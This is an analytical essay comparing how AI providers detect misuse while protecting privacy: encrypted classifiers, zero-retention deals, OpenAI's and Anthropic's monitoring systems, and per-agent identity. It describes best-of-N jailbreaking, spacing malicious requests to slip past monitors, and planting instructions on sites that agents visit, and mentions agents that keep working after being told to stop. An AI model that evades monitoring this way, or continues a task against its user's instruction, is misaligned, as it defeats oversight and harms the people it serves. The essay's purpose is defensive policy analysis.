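At 15 seconds each, classifying the earlier example's 100 million interactions with BERT-Base would occupy about 580 H100s for the whole month. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent, this would cost about $1.25 million, or just over one cent per interaction, which a large provider could afford. But the estimate is based on interactions of about 100 words, and an agent's session can run to many thousands. BERT-Base is also poor at distinguishing a port scanner meant for attack from one meant for defence. Using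 Llama-3-8B instead would raise the bill to nearly $8 million.

To keep the prompt from the provider, the chatbot would have to run under encryption too. At Kanpak and Unat's speeds, a 100-token reply would take more than 16 hours.

Multi-party computation is also slow for large models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, while sealed hardware adds less than 7% overhead to ordinary processing. Multi-party computation is faster for small models, and its speed on them is still improving. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a quarter less waiting time than the previous best system of its kind for BERT-large, a bigger relative of BERT-Base, on two servers with one chip each.

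*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects that running a 70-billion-parameter model with current cryptographic methods would take 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary processing. Each token would require 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, however fast the chips were. These figures are extrapolated from smaller models, but they would have to be hundreds of times too high for an encrypted chatbot of that size to be pleasant to use.

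Another approach reduces computation by encrypting much less. SealCall, a system described in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026), checks whether an AI agent's next action goes beyond what its user authorised. Software on the user's side reads the task and the proposed action, turns them into as few as 256 numbers, and encrypts those numbers. An outside auditor then compares them with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, which takes 0.176 seconds. On 1,252 test actions, the method scored 0.84 on a measure that counts both missed dangers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It is fast because the user's side does nearly all the language processing in plaintext, so, much like local classification, it depends on the user's device running the software as intended.

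### Who can decrypt the label

Encryption can hide the label so well that nobody can count it. In *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the server runs a safety classifier on an encrypted prompt and obtains an encrypted verdict $g$, which is 1 for a safe request and 0 for a harmful one. If $Y$ is the chatbot's answer and $R$ is a standard refusal, the server computes

$$Z = gY + (1-g)R.$$

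When the user decrypts $Z$, they find the answer if their request was harmless and the refusal if they asked for malware. The server also adds random noise to refusals, because $g$ is never exactly 0 and a trace of the forbidden answer could otherwise survive. Only the user has the key, so the server cannot read the request, the reply or the verdict. If it refuses 95 requests for malware in March, it cannot tell that it refused any. SealCall has the same limitation, because its decryption key stays on the user's side.

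To get a total, a provider could have the user's software decrypt the label and report it by secret sharing, but this again relies on the device. Or several organisations could each hold part of a decryption key, add up the encrypted labels and decrypt only the sum. If people encrypted their prompts under the same key, those organisations could also cooperate to read the prompts.

Multi-party computation makes a total easier to produce, because the servers finish with shares of each label and can add them up as they did for Maria, Tom and Aisha. But the servers also hold shares of the text, so if they colluded, they would learn everything Maria wrote about Mr Hobbs, rather than just her label of 0 as in the simpler system.

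The next table shows what the provider can still see under each arrangement, assuming the software works as described and independent organisations run the servers.

| Arrangement | Provider can read the text | Provider can find individual labels | A total comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device classifies, chatbot runs in the cloud | Yes | Yes, by classifying the text itself | Yes |
| Device classifies and runs the chatbot | No | No | Yes |
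| Classifier runs under encryption, chatbot reads plaintext | Yes | Yes, by classifying the text itself | Only if the key holders allow it |
| Both run under homomorphic encryption, user has the key | No | No | Only if the user's device reports it |
| Both run on text split between servers | Only if the operators collude | Only if the operators collude | Yes |

A useful trial of on-device classification would run a published classifier on volunteers' phones, using invented conversations with perhaps 100 dangerous ones among a million. The researchers would know the true count, so they could check how close the total came. They could also measure how long the phones took and how much battery they used. Even a close total would not be enough for a national count, because a trial of that size couldn't measure the false-flag rate precisely enough.

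To test encryption, researchers would have to measure a whole conversation of several thousand tokens with a chatbot that people would choose to use, including the network traffic and the final count. Timing one small classifier on 100 words is not enough. If encryption only doubled the cost of a reply, hospitals and law firms might well pay for it.

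## Whether misuse can be detected without the provider keeping the text

Hospitals and law firms can't yet buy a good encrypted chatbot, so such organisations have often relied on zero-retention contracts. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these for its strongest models, because it wanted to look for misuse across many requests. OpenAI then proposed a way for businesses to keep zero retention while still allowing misuse to be detected across requests, and by September Anthropic was proposing something similar.

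### What zero retention leaves behind

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days when businesses connect their own software to its models, and longer if the law or safety requires it. According to its developer guide, these logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier output. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their text left out of the logs, and even then some features aren't covered. For instance, OpenAI's service for storing conversations keeps them until the customer deletes them.

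Anthropic's version also has exceptions. The company reserves the right to store text where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, according to *Zero Data Retention*, its guide for users of its programming agent Claude Code. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. It may therefore have a record that a law firm's request looked like malware without having the request itself.

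Although zero-retention customers are exempt from Clio, Anthropic could count misuse among them without any new inspection, by adding up the labels its software already assigns to their requests. But it would normally have discarded the text by the time anyone wanted to examine a request more closely.

### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

On June 9 Anthropic began keeping all prompts to and responses from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule, which by November included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule also applies when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Eligible businesses could keep zero retention if they stayed with older models.

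Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its clearest example, in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each variation succeeds with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

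$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 78%. The real figure would probably be lower, because variations of one request tend to fail for the same reason. A classifier that examines requests separately might rate each of the 300 as slightly odd, while software that compares them would detect that one account had sent almost the same thing 300 times.

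Stolen passwords create a similar problem. A thief using a bank's account may send requests that would look normal coming from a software company, and the provider could tell that something was wrong only by comparing them with the bank's usual requests.

OpenAI describes much the same problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI gave the example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI also worries about agents that continue a task after their user has told them to stop, which software can recognise only by comparing the agent's actions with the earlier instruction. The companies therefore agree that checking one request at a time is insufficient, but they disagree about who should hold the text in the meantime.

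By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company keeps. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic logs each access in a record the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

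Most flags for rare dangers are false, so under the exception for flagged text, much of what Anthropic keeps longest may come from people who did nothing wrong.

### Why businesses objected

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses found it difficult to use Anthropic's most capable models with sensitive information under the new data retention rule. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* that the rule angered some customers.

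Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published September 1, describes why some businesses don't want a provider to keep their data. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A law firm might be unable to let even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer read a client's file.

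These objections are mostly about control, and they would apply even if nobody at Anthropic ever opened a conversation. None of the customers Anthropic quotes objects to software examining their text. This is some evidence that large businesses mind the provider keeping their text more than they mind software inspecting it. However, Anthropic chose the quotations, and a company's security chief has different worries from a person asking about an embarrassing medical problem.

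### How Private Safety Processing works

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a new technique that it believes will let it serve its most advanced models safely without retaining business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Suppose a bank uses the system, and someone with a stolen password uses the bank's account to plan an attack over several days. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request as it arrives. The text then goes into storage that the bank controls, where OpenAI's software examines related interactions together and detects the pattern. The bank receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff don't get the text, even after the activity is flagged.

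In the August announcement, OpenAI also described an option it was developing for customers who want OpenAI to store the text. The customer would control the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff would have no copy.

In either case the classifier needs readable text, so some program has to decrypt what the customer has stored. Cloud companies often let a customer authorise a program to use a key without giving any person a copy, which would be consistent with OpenAI's description. The protection would then depend on what that program can do with the decrypted text. OpenAI did not explain this step in August and left the technical details to a white paper. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists that paper in its references with the date September 22.

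CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who says OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is entirely feasible because security teams have worked from indirect indicators for a generation. He thinks verification is the hard part. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

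That division makes appeals awkward. If OpenAI suspends the bank's account over a severe cyber alert, the bank can search its own records, decide that its staff were running an authorised security test, and send OpenAI the messages that prove it. This is better than having an OpenAI employee browse everything. But a law firm may be unable to share the relevant messages without breaking a client's confidence. OpenAI would then have to decide about the account from only a category and a severity rating, and would have trouble telling an innocent firm bound by confidentiality from a guilty one that refused to explain itself.

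### The fallback arrangements

OpenAI's developer guide describes several arrangements whose names are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | Where the text is after processing | When OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | OpenAI doesn't keep it | They can't |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | If the customer shares it |
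| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | In encrypted logs that OpenAI manages | If the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | After a classifier flags it |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, isn't always the customer's choice. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first. In its short description in the guide, OpenAI says the logs are encrypted but doesn't say who has the keys.

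For some services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests under Private Retention for software to review. A usable count of rare dangerous uses requires rechecking both groups, and OpenAI plans to do this without human readers.

Safety Retention is more intrusive. OpenAI can impose it on a customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, and its staff can then read the flagged text. The customer's other text stays under the previous terms.

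These fallbacks narrow the gap between the companies. Anthropic made retention the default for everyone who wanted its best models, while OpenAI can keep text only in exceptional cases, for automated review and, if the case is serious, human review. A customer's choice between them in August therefore depended partly on how far the customer trusted OpenAI to use those exceptions sparingly.

None of the first three arrangements in the table applies fully to images of suspected child abuse. OpenAI scans pictures and files when customers submit them. If its classifier finds possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to examine and, if necessary, report. So if the classifier mistakes a family photograph for abuse, a human reviewer may look at it even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

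### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. The company says it developed the design with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks.

Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. If it finds any, it alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that chooses only the keys would still leave its text with Anthropic. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage.

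The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they now also have to answer the alerts. This may be easy for a bank with a large security department but could be a real burden for a small clinic.

While they wait for the system, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic lists only Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under the exemption, although Willing's headline also includes Mythos. The arrangement is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply. Other customers remain under the 30-day rule.

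Anthropic had hoped to make the system broadly available in the autumn. By November 24 it had entered public beta, so customers can use it while Anthropic is still testing it, but it is not yet generally available (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). In the beta, customers keep the prompts and responses the system covers and investigate the alerts internally (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

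Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose password has been stolen, because the victim has good reason to act quickly. If the customer is the attacker, such as a front company set up to write malware, the alert warns it that its misuse has been detected. Eligibility checks should keep out many such companies, and Anthropic can still block individual requests. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it.

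### What an employer can see

Gogia observes that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. The ability to read people's text moves to the customer too.

Suppose Maria works at the bank and uses its Claude account to improve her letter to Mr Hobbs about her mouldy bedroom. Under ordinary zero retention, Anthropic would discard the letter, and the bank would have a copy only if it kept its own logs. With the new safeguards and customer storage, the bank has to keep the letter for as long as the software needs it. Anthropic's staff can't read it, but the bank's security staff might, and Maria may mind a colleague reading it more than a stranger at Anthropic.

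The customer in these announcements is an organisation, and measures that protect it from its provider can expose the people inside it. Employers could already monitor work accounts, though, and most employees probably expect some monitoring. Police or opposing lawyers could also demand the stored text from the bank instead of from Anthropic.

### Detecting patterns without keeping conversations

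Under both companies' customer-storage systems, the provider keeps no lasting copy of the text, but someone else does. This leaves open whether software could detect a pattern of misuse if nobody kept the text.

Gogia's answer is that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps something from earlier. That something could be very small. After each request, the software could update one number for the account and discard the words. Suppose the classifier judges that a request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. On its own this is weak evidence, but evidence accumulates. If $L_i$ is that ratio for request $i$, and the requests are independent, then

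$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n.$$

If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, 30 such requests from an account multiply the odds that it is an attacker's by about 190,000, which makes that more likely than not. The software can calculate this without keeping any of the text. However, the calculation assumes the requests are independent, which overstates the evidence, because an honest security researcher might send 30 suspicious requests for the same innocent reason.

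A running score also fails when each request looks ordinary. Suppose a user asks on Monday for a program that encrypts all the files in a folder, a sensible way to protect a laptop. On Wednesday the user asks how to delete a computer's backup copies, and on Friday for a firm letter demanding payment. Each request has a ratio of about 1, so the score hardly moves. Someone who read all three might suspect ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay.

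To catch that sequence, the software would have to keep at least a short description of each request. Descriptions take up less space than conversations but can be just as sensitive. For many people, "The user asked how to contest a parent's will" would be the part they most wanted to hide. Records that can help reveal more kinds of misuse generally also reveal more about everyone else.

Keeping full text also lets investigators go back to it. If Anthropic learned of a new kind of attack in late November, its software could search the previous month's text for earlier cases. It couldn't do that if it had kept only the scores from an older classifier, calculated before anyone knew what to look for.

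Even a provider that keeps the full text can miss misuse. A patient attacker who needed three requests could send them 20 days apart, and a 30-day window would never contain more than two. An attacker could also divide the requests between accounts belonging to several companies. Clio's safety version exposed a spam network by comparing many accounts whose conversations Anthropic held together. That comparison becomes harder if each customer's text is stored separately under its own key. Anthropic says its new system can detect misuse across accounts, but its announcement doesn't explain whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers.

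### Turning alerts into public counts

Like sealed hardware, these systems let software label a conversation that no employee of the provider can open. They are worse for someone who objects to the labelling itself, because the software now examines weeks of conversation together instead of one request at a time.

The alerts also aren't anonymous, because OpenAI needs to know which customer an alert concerns before it can decide whether to act against that customer.

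A provider could nevertheless add up its alerts and publish the totals, without names. OpenAI's signals already have a category, so it could report how many in March concerned malware. For Anthropic, this would depend on whether it keeps a record of the alerts it sends to customers, which it doesn't specify in the announcement.

A total of these alerts would count suspicious patterns. One alert might cover 300 attempts at the same request, or three ordinary requests that look bad together, so it would make no sense to add the total to another provider's count of single interactions.

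At the same error rate, monitoring business accounts produces fewer false alerts than monitoring requests, because a provider has far fewer accounts. If it monitored 50,000 accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them in a month, there would be 50 false alerts, few enough for people to check every one. In the earlier example of 100 million interactions, the same error rate produced about 100,000 false alerts.

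A provider that doesn't keep the text can't check whether its alerts are right, but its customers can, and they could report back. Suppose a provider sends 200 alerts, and customers answer 120 of them and confirm 30. Even if every answer is honest, the number of correct alerts could be anywhere from 30 to 110, because the 80 unanswered alerts might all be false or all be right. The answers also won't always be honest. A company whose employee was writing malware has a good reason to describe it as authorised testing, especially if the provider might close its account.

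An outside auditor could check the alerts without giving the provider any text, by visiting customers and reading a random sample of the flagged conversations on the customers' own systems. If there were 200 alerts, reading about 65 would be enough to estimate, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, what share were right. Customers with confidential files would need auditors they were allowed to admit, which the banks, at least, already have. The sample would not include attacks that the software missed. To estimate those, the auditor would have to stage attacks on the accounts of willing customers and count how many produced an alert.

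I would not expect customers to welcome any of this, and without it a public total would be hard to trust.

### People with ordinary accounts

This dispute is almost entirely about businesses. OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic says it already kept the conversations of people with consumer accounts, so its June rule changed nothing for them.

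People whose employers had lawyers to negotiate protection have the most of it. Someone who asks ChatGPT at home about leaving a violent husband has less protection than a bank analyst who asks it to tidy a spreadsheet at work.

The difference has practical reasons. A consumer has no cloud storage account for the provider's software to monitor and no security team to investigate an alert. An alert sent to the user would often reach the person suspected of misuse. Storing the text on the provider's servers under a key kept only on the user's phone might solve the storage problem, but there would still be no security team to investigate alerts.

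### Comparing the designs on the same attacks

Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including sophisticated cyberattacks. Neither company's announcement includes the number of attacks that its software detected only by examining several requests together. Without that number, customers can't tell how much the 30-day rule improved safety.

Anthropic is well placed to test whether misuse can be detected without keeping the text. It has kept conversations with its strongest models since June, and must by now have confirmed some cases of misuse. It could run its single-request classifiers on those cases and publish how many they would have caught on their own. A result of 48 out of 50 would make zero retention look nearly as safe as keeping everything, while 20 out of 50 would leave customers with a much weaker case against retention. The test would still leave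 out attacks that neither the classifiers nor the review of kept conversations found.

A better test would stage the same attacks under each arrangement. Outside testers could write campaigns, some with hundreds of similar requests and others with a few harmless-looking ones spread over several weeks or several customers' accounts. They would run each campaign against single-request classifiers, each company's system with customer storage, and a system in which the provider keeps the text and its staff may review it. About 200 campaigns under each arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 80% one.

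The testers should publish the detection rates side by side, along with the number of false alerts per thousand honest accounts and how long each attack took to notice. They should also record how often human review changed the result. If provider staff who could read the text caught hardly any more attacks than the customers' own staff, letting them read it would be hard to justify.

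## How to count inspection when comparing telemetry with per-agent identity

The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic are building need software to read the text, wherever it ends up. Per-agent identity, which would make each agent traceable to a responsible person, seems to avoid that. Whether it is less intrusive than telemetry depends on what the identifier reveals and how much of the provider's reading one counts against telemetry.

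### What the identifier reveals

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent at work. The ID contains a unique string of characters and may link to other information, such as a description of the system, its past incidents and the IDs of any agents it has created. The agent sends its ID whenever it contacts a website or another agent. The string can be random, so it need not reveal who the user is. The paper suggests attaching the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps showing it only to government authorities.

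*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent could be traced to a person. Somebody checks the user's legal identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. An agent has no face or fingerprint to check, as *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, points out, so the link has to be cryptographic. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold users' names, as a registry holds the names behind car number plates, and release them when necessary, much as internet companies identify customers for criminal investigations. The 2025 paper doesn't settle who could ask for a name and on what conditions, and how much privacy users lose depends heavily on the answer.

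The 2024 paper gives a telephone scam as an example. A fraudster's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different providers, to call victims. The telephone company records each call with the calling sub-agent's ID. After victims complain, the police take the IDs to the providers and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user by tracing internet addresses instead, so the IDs may only save time.

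American standards work on agent identity is at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, began it in February with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). That paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In *Back to the Future*, a post from August, NIST complains that users share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard for a website to tell an agent from its user. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, linked to whoever operates it. Existing standards can do much of this inside a company. Consumer agents are harder, and NIST says work on them at FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is still in its early phases. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity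 Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

Security is the main motive for this work, but some officials also want IDs for government use. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August the American intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and said the government had no unified system for them across its agencies. Even if today's protocols are widely adopted, they might not settle who is legally responsible for an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that they leave that question open.

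### What people could lose

Proponents of agent IDs list many of the civil-liberties objections themselves. Chan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that reduced anonymity, or even the threat of it, could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to send a regulator evidence that her hospital falsified records. If the agent's ID leads to her name in a registry, she has to trust everyone who can open the registry or order someone else to open it.

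An ID can also expose people who never do anything dramatic. Websites could record IDs and use them like cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. An agent that works for the same person for months would leave a long trail. *AgentDID* (2026), which describes a way for agents to prove their identity to each other, acknowledges that repeated checks can reveal sensitive patterns of behaviour, and leaves the problem to future work. Thieves could also use a leaked log to find out which agents handle large payments and which websites those agents visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

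If most websites came to prefer agents with IDs, someone who runs a model on a home computer might be shut out unless they moved to a provider that issues IDs. Websites could also attach user information to IDs because it seems to predict fraud, and then turn away people who have done nothing wrong. For these reasons, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Websites could slow down agents without IDs, but should still let them in.

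That recommendation is much milder than requiring every agent to identify itself everywhere. At the other extreme, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes checking the operator's biometrics and producing cryptographic proof of which code the agent ran. This would make agents harder to hijack, but also harder to use anonymously.

### Hiding the name behind the identifier

China has built a national system, described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), that tries to make agents traceable without telling websites whose they are. The user proves their identity once, with a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives another government body, the State Information Center, a reference number but no name, and the Center links that number to the user's agent. A website can then verify that a real person is behind the agent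 without learning who that person is.

To find the person, a legal authority has to make the Center hand over the reference number and then make the ministry look up the name. A thief who broke into only one of the two databases couldn't match names to agents. But both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an official who can compel both. The system doesn't notify the person, and no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace.

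He and colleagues state these weaknesses plainly, although three of the paper's four authors work for organisations that help run the system. They also concede that a cryptographic design that requires several key holders to cooperate would resist abuse better. The paper appeared in July 2026, before a public launch planned for that quarter, so it contains no results from public use. Registration is voluntary, but websites can require it.

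The system hides names from websites but not patterns. Websites that check an agent's credentials keep a record of each call, and the agent has the same public identifier everywhere. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) offers a useful way to describe the danger. It gives an agent a separate partial identity in each domain, such as banking or health. If $P_d$ is what domain $d$ knows and $D$ is the set of all domains, the total identity is

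$$I = \bigcup_{d \in D} \{(d, P_d)\}.$$

It is all the information the domains hold about the user, taken together. Partial identities protect the user only as long as nobody can combine that information.

One way to prevent that is to give every website a different identifier for the same agent. If $k$ is a secret key, $s$ is the name of the website and $h$ is a fingerprint function like the one in attestation reports, the identifier could be

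$$p_s = h(k \,\|\, s).$$

If a bank and a bookshop compared records, they would find two unrelated strings, though whoever held $k$ could still connect them. The bank could therefore no longer warn the bookshop about a rogue agent without involving the key holder. This removes part of what the proposers want, since recognising the same agent in several places is one of the main reasons for having IDs.

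### Maria buys some tablets

Suppose Maria suspects that she has genital herpes. She asks an agent that runs on a provider's ordinary servers to read about the symptoms, look through a patients' forum and order antiviral tablets from an online pharmacy. The pharmacy needs her name, her address and answers to some medical questions.

Under telemetry, a classifier checks Maria's session for dangerous uses and should label it 0. But a classifier for biological weapons could well mistakenly flag somebody reading about a virus and ordering drugs. Her session would then get a second, closer check before the software cleared it, and the national total wouldn't change. The health website could detect that an agent had visited, but probably not whose agent it was.

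Under per-agent identity, the provider runs the same agent and receives the same text, but the agent also shows its identifier to all three websites. The health website records that agent 4417 read about herpes, the forum records which discussions it opened, and the pharmacy records that agent 4417 ordered tablets for Maria. If one advertising company receives data from all three, it can link her name to everything the agent read.

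China's split between two agencies wouldn't prevent this, because Maria gave the pharmacy her name herself, so nobody has to ask either agency. A different identifier for each website would largely prevent it, provided the websites had no other way to match their records. A rule requiring ID only for large payments would also largely prevent it, since a packet of tablets would cost too little to need one.

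The table compares the two regimes, assuming that the provider stores readable text and that the agent has one lasting identifier.

| Observer | Under telemetry | Under per-agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Maria's text, her account and the link between them, plus a label | Her text, her account and the link, plus her agent's identifier |
| Each website | What the agent does there, and her name if she gives it | The same, plus an identifier that it can match with other websites' records |
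| State, without a legal demand | A total | Nothing, unless it runs the registry |
| State, with a legal demand | Her stored text and any stored label | Her stored text, and the name behind any identifier a website has recorded |
| Public | A total | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the records |

The provider learns almost the same things under telemetry as under per-agent identity. Identity mainly changes what websites can learn and what the state can do with their records. Yet critics of telemetry often object most to the provider reading content, so a fair comparison needs a rule for when that reading counts.

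### Three ways to count the reading

Total accounting counts every inspection that telemetry depends on. Marginal accounting counts only the inspections that would not otherwise happen. If $T$ is the set of interactions that software inspects under a reporting duty, and $B$ is the set it would inspect anyway, then

$$\text{total} = |T|, \qquad \text{marginal} = |T \setminus B|.$$

Suppose a provider handles 100 million interactions a month. It already runs misuse classifiers on 98 million of them, and the other 2 million come from businesses whose contracts exempt them from the classifiers. If a new law requires a complete count, the provider inspects 100 million interactions in total, and the marginal figure, meaning the inspections the law adds, is 2 million.

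The case for total accounting is that the count requires reading sessions, so people who want the count should answer for all of that reading. Otherwise, the enforcement team, the product researchers and the government could each say that the software was going to read Maria's session anyway, and nobody would have to justify reading it. Total accounting also gives engineers credit for a design that needs less reading.

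The weakness of total accounting is that it counts the same inspection more than once. If enforcement, research and telemetry all use the same 100 million labels, it records 300 million inspections when the software carried out 100 million. It also misleads a legislature about how much inspection the legislature can prevent. Repealing the law would spare 2 million interactions from inspection, but the provider would still read the other 98 million.

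Marginal accounting is a good choice for a vote on a particular law because it directly addresses the legislature's question. But it has to include repeated readings. A usable count requires a second reading of flagged requests, which a provider that only blocks them may never do. The simple formula misses this second reading because those interactions were already in $B$.

A more serious objection is that marginal accounting rewards past intrusion. A reporting duty appears to add almost no inspection at a company that already reads everything, but a lot at one that reads nothing. If the companies that read nothing began inspecting content one company at a time, each new step would look small compared with what had become normal.

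Normal practice can also shift toward less inspection. Suppose the provider would have moved its customers to sealed chatbots with no misuse classifier after two years, but a badly drafted law made it keep classifying readable text for five. All 98 million monthly inspections in the last 36 months would then be due to the law, about 3.5 billion in total. A comparison with today's practice would leave them out, because the provider already makes that many inspections each month. OpenAI is testing sealed processing with business customers, so this possibility deserves more weight than it would have a few years ago.

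Capability accounting ignores how much software reads today and asks what somebody could turn the system to. For telemetry, the worry is that a provider could use the same classifier to list the people behind a total, as the safety version of Clio already lets Anthropic's staff do. For identity, it is that a government could combine the registry with websites' records and reconstruct where people's agents had been. One could write the cost as

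$$\sum_j p_j h_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the chance that somebody turns the system to use $j$, and $h_j$ is the harm if they do.

This rule gives weight to the concerns of people who fear a future government more than the present one. Small risks also add up, so a 1% chance of serious abuse each year becomes about 18% over twenty years. But nobody knows whether the yearly chance is 1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the risk over twenty years is only 0.2%. Someone determined to oppose either system can usually imagine a use bad enough to justify rejecting it.

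The rule is more helpful for comparing existing capabilities with new ones. Telemetry adds relatively little to what a provider with readable text can already do. A shared identifier that lets unrelated websites match their records is a larger addition. A reporting duty adds more if it makes a provider keep text or labels it would otherwise have deleted.

He and colleagues suggest choosing between identity systems by asking whether companies or the state are the greater threat to the user. That question helps here too. Someone who mainly fears the state should prefer that it receive totals rather than run a registry. Someone who mainly fears websites and advertisers might accept a registry that hides names from them, though Maria's pharmacy shows how easily a name can leak. Neither regime does much to protect someone who mainly fears the provider, unless the agent runs on sealed hardware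 or at home.

### Where the baseline decides the result

Suppose first that a provider classifies every interaction to enforce its own rules, and would do so under either regime. That inspection then doesn't affect the comparison under any counting rule except a lopsided one that counts it only against telemetry. The remaining comparison is between the extra checking needed for an accurate count and the trail that identifiers leave. If software does the checking and then deletes the labels, telemetry probably reduces users' privacy less than a lasting identifier would.

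Suppose a law firm has a contract under which no misuse classifier reads its requests. A reporting duty that covered the firm would force somebody to start reading them, and all of that reading would count against telemetry even under marginal accounting. An identity requirement that applied only when the firm's agents moved large sums of money would be much less intrusive, since the bank already knows who its customer is.

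How much an identifier reveals also depends on what the service would know without it. Maria's pharmacy already knows her name, so an identifier there reveals little new. It reveals more to the health website, which she could otherwise have read anonymously. But if she had given her agent the password to her account on that website, a practice NIST criticizes, the website's operator would already know whose agent it was. An identifier might then expose less, if it replaced a login that carried her name.

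In China's system, agents run on their owners' computers, phones or cloud accounts. If the model runs there too, no AI company receives the text, so no provider can use a classifier to count dangerous use. Telemetry would then require new software on the owner's machine. Per-agent identity would not require anyone to read the text, at least until something went wrong.

### Finding harm early

With per-agent identity, tracing an agent after a crime requires little reading. The telephone company gives the police an identifier, and the registry gives them a name. Proving what the user intended may require more reading. In the scam example, the police may need a warrant for the providers' logs, but they would be reading the logs of a suspect whom victims had complained about. If complaints led investigators to read 1,000 sessions a month, they would read one session for every 100,000 that a classifier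 reads in the example above.

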